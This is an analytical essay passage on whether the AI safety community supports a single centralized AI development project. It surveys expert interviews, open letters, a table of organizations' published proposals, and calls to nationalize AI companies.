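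In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), the research nonprofit FAR.AI published interviews with 17 safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked them to imagine that the safety community had prevented a catastrophe and to explain how. They mostly talked about technical solutions, a culture of safety among researchers, sensible regulation and basic science. They could have brought up a single project to develop AI, but it was not among the main themes, which is mild evidence that few of them considered it a priority at the time. Nobody from MIRI was available to take part.

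### What people agreed to when they signed open letters

Open letters reach far more people than these surveys, but organizers usually choose wording that people with quite different plans can accept.

The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. An early list of signatories had more than 700 names, including Nobel laureates, according to the unofficial wiki *Pause Advocacy*. The Center for AI Safety later put the total at 50,000. Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs the institute, invited the heads of all the American frontier labs to sign, but none did.

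This ban would apply to government laboratories as well as companies, so for now it would also rule out a single centralized project to build superintelligence. Any number of companies could still build weaker AI. Once the conditions were met, one developer or many could build superintelligence.

Employees of frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier* on July 28, 2026. It asks Washington to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier," but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, who had spoken with many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

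A copy of the list saved that day has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. By August 2, the list had 1,324 signatures, including that of Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later left (Willison, 2026).

These numbers are impressive, but most employees did not sign the letter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an estimate that about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed. Many of the others may never have seen the letter, or may not work on AI research. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Signing was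 therefore probably fairly safe at those two companies, yet almost a quarter of the signatories on the saved list withheld their names.

The letter's request assumes that several companies and countries will keep building AI, since a single developer would not need tools to coordinate with competitors. Among the signatories, Vie McCoy of OpenAI opposed stopping and looked forward to a future with many superintelligences, while Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, criticized the letter for playing down the danger.

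*The MisAnthropic Statement*, from November 2026, accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about it, and urges people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power." It doesn't ask for a law, a limit or a change of ownership. The Center for AI Safety led the effort, which had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

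Soares, Tegmark, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and three leaders of PauseAI signed. So did Guillaume Verdon, who promotes faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Someone could sign because they wanted nobody to build superintelligence, or because they wanted everyone to have access to powerful AI. Signers could agree that Anthropic should not dominate without agreeing on how many developers there should be.

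None of the three letters calls for a single project. But this is only weak evidence that few people want one, because an organizer hoping for a thousand signatures would probably avoid such a divisive demand.

### Counting published positions

Published plans are more specific. The table covers the main organizations and authors whose proposals either specify who may build frontier AI or would leave the current developers in place. It omits Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX because they have said too little on the subject.

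| Organization or authors | How many may build | Who owns them | Who can say no | Latest source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Any number that pass tests | Private companies | A government agency or testers it licenses | November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Several, at a controlled speed | Private companies | Mostly OpenAI, until governments set standards | September 2026 |
| Google DeepMind (Hassabis) | One joint project, perhaps alongside others | Unclear | Unclear, though one international body would monitor other projects | 2025 |
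| Sastry and colleagues | Any number | No change | A regulator, if governments want one | 2024 |
| RAND and CNAS authors on chip controls | Any number | No change | The US government, over chip exports | 2025 |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Any number | No change | Rival governments, by threatening sabotage | September 2025 |
| AI Futures Project | Dozens | Private companies | Governments jointly | 2026 |
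| MIRI | None | Nobody | The US and Chinese governments, each with a veto | July 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute | Any number, but nobody may build superintelligence | No change | Governments | October 2025 |
| ControlAI | Licensed companies, but nobody may build superintelligence | Private companies | Governments and an international agency | 2025 |
| Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis | One | Member states | Member states | 2023 |
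| Brundage | One joint civilian project | Many countries and companies | Unclear | 2024 |
| Forethought | One international project, with limited exceptions | Mostly governments | The founding governments, by weighted vote | January 2026 |
| Aschenbrenner | One | The US government, perhaps with contractors | The US government | 2024 |
| Bostrom | One or several | Shareholders around the world | The host government | 2025 |

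Four of the fifteen clearly favor a single project: Hausenloy and his co-authors, Brundage, Forethought and Aschenbrenner. Hassabis would be a fifth if he wants the joint project to replace its competitors. Six would leave several developers in place, three would ban superintelligence or go further, and Bostrom takes no side.

Only Aschenbrenner's project is national, and he described it mainly as a forecast. The support is also old. Of the eleven positions with a source from 2025 or later, only Forethought's clearly favors a single project. Its support is tentative, and it had earlier leaned against a single Western project.

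The count changes a great deal if centralization also includes chip consolidation or a central authority.

| What counts as centralization | Clear supporters | If Hassabis counts |
|---|---|---|
| One national project | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| One project of any kind | 4 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| One project, or chip consolidation | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| One project, or a central authority | 9 of 15 | 10 of 15 |

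If centralization includes consolidating chips, MIRI also counts as a supporter, because it would move chips into monitored sites. If it includes a central authority, MIRI, Anthropic, the AI Futures Project, the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI also count, because each wants governments or an agency to be able to stop developers. OpenAI would also count if it still wants the international inspectorate it proposed in 2023. The share of these positions that support centralization could therefore be about a quarter or well over half, depending on the definition.

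### What a count of organizations gets wrong

Each row counts the same, although Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees and Aschenbrenner is one person. Weighting the rows by number of employees wouldn't help much, because a lab's employees don't necessarily agree with its chief executive, and the largest companies would outweigh everyone else.

Some people are also connected to more than one row of the table, so it contains fewer than fifteen independent opinions. Miotti co-wrote the MAGIC proposal and now runs ControlAI, which wants a ban first. Brundage, who favors a joint project, also helped write the 2024 compute governance paper, which does not endorse one. Lennart Heim co-wrote that paper, later worked at RAND, and was part of the team behind the 2023 expert survey.

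*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a strategy essay by someone pessimistic about alignment, says that far more funding goes to making AI safe during a race than to stopping the race, but it gives no figures. If that is right, the published plans probably overstate how many people accept that development will continue, because funding affects who has time to write proposals.

Support for centralization is hard to measure partly because many safety researchers study how models work and have never published a view on how many companies should build them. Others may keep quiet to protect their jobs. According to Tegmark, an employee of a leading AI company said he would have signed the superintelligence statement if he hadn't feared the professional consequences. Published designs may also exaggerate support for a single project, because people who like the idea have more reason to write one in detail than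 people who dislike it.

The result could also depend on which rows the table includes, though one check suggests it is fairly stable. The table omits three treaty proposals discussed earlier. One would put most frontier compute under an international organization, and the other two would let companies build AI under oversight. Including all three would bring support for a single project to 5 of 18, still a little over a quarter.

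A short survey would be much better evidence. Researchers could randomly sample 200 staff from labs and safety organizations and ask separately whether they support having a single AI developer, consolidating chips, and creating a central authority. If everyone replied, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points.

### Does the community have two camps?

In October 2025, Tegmark proposed a simpler description that divided the safety community into Camp A, which wants to "race to superintelligence safely," and Camp B, which doesn't want to race. People in Camp A think superintelligence is inevitable and want their own company or country to build it first. He also thought Camp A tended to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B wanted binding safety standards.

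The division into Camp A and Camp B reflects a real disagreement, since no head of an American frontier lab signed the superintelligence statement. But it doesn't help much in identifying supporters of a single project, because they belong to both camps. Aschenbrenner fits Camp A, and MAGIC fits Camp B. Amodei has become harder to place since he began asking for binding rules.

*Plan 1 and Plan 2* offers an alternative to Tegmark's camps. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination, so that humanity can build superintelligence safely later. Plan 2 is to make the transition go well even if the race continues. The author stresses that the plans are compatible, and worries that asking people to choose a side will discourage those working on Plan 2 from supporting Plan 1. This framing fits the AI Futures Project better than Tegmark's does, because the group wants an international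 deal but also proposes ways to slow American companies without one.

The essay doesn't address the number of developers either. According to a footnote, Plan 1 could be a ban on AI research with or without a safety project at the end. In the discussion below the essay, one critic argued that most of the relevant power belongs to people who don't sincerely hold either view. If so, it would be hard to predict policy from what safety researchers believe.

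Others see many more groups. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing voices, but it also covers figures well outside the safety community, such as Steve Bannon. A critic of the summit survey named at least six groups that care about existential risk, including those around MIRI, Anthropic, PauseAI and academic machine learning.

It is more useful to treat the number of AI developers and their speed as separate questions. Aschenbrenner wanted one developer moving fast, MAGIC proposed one moving slowly, and the AI Futures Project wants dozens moving slowly. Someone who supports export controls to preserve America's lead may want many American companies moving fast.

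The safety community's current political disputes are mostly about issues other than centralization. In June, safety advocates disagreed about the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill with transparency rules and $100 million a year for the government's AI standards center. They were divided over whether the bill was good enough, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, and not over how many companies should build AI.

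### Who wants to nationalize AI companies

The most direct recent call for nationalization comes from outside the safety community. Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, made the case in October 2026 in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. After readers mistook it for a call to bail out the companies' owners, he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that he would pay the owners nothing. He suggested using the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry. He wants the American left to become comfortable with taking industries from their owners. He acknowledges that AI is somewhat outside his usual subject.

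Ackerman cites warnings from safety researchers Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic and accused the labs of gambling with people's lives. Both had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which does not propose a change of ownership. Their warnings are evidence that some insiders are frightened, but not that they want the government to take over.

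Other proposals from the left are more modest. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the large AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund, as Hale (2026) reports in *'The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us'*. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) defends government stakes in major companies for their civic benefits. Neither idea would necessarily reduce the number of developers, because the government could own half or all of several companies and still let them compete.

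Sanders also has a bill with Representative Greg Casar that would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reported that in a poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, 68 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. The poll is much stronger evidence about public opinion than anything available on researchers' opinions, but it measures support for stopping AI companies, not for the government replacing them.

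None of the organizations in the table currently asks the United States to nationalize its AI companies. The closest proposal from within the safety community is Aschenbrenner's government project, which he expected companies to join under contract rather than lose their property.
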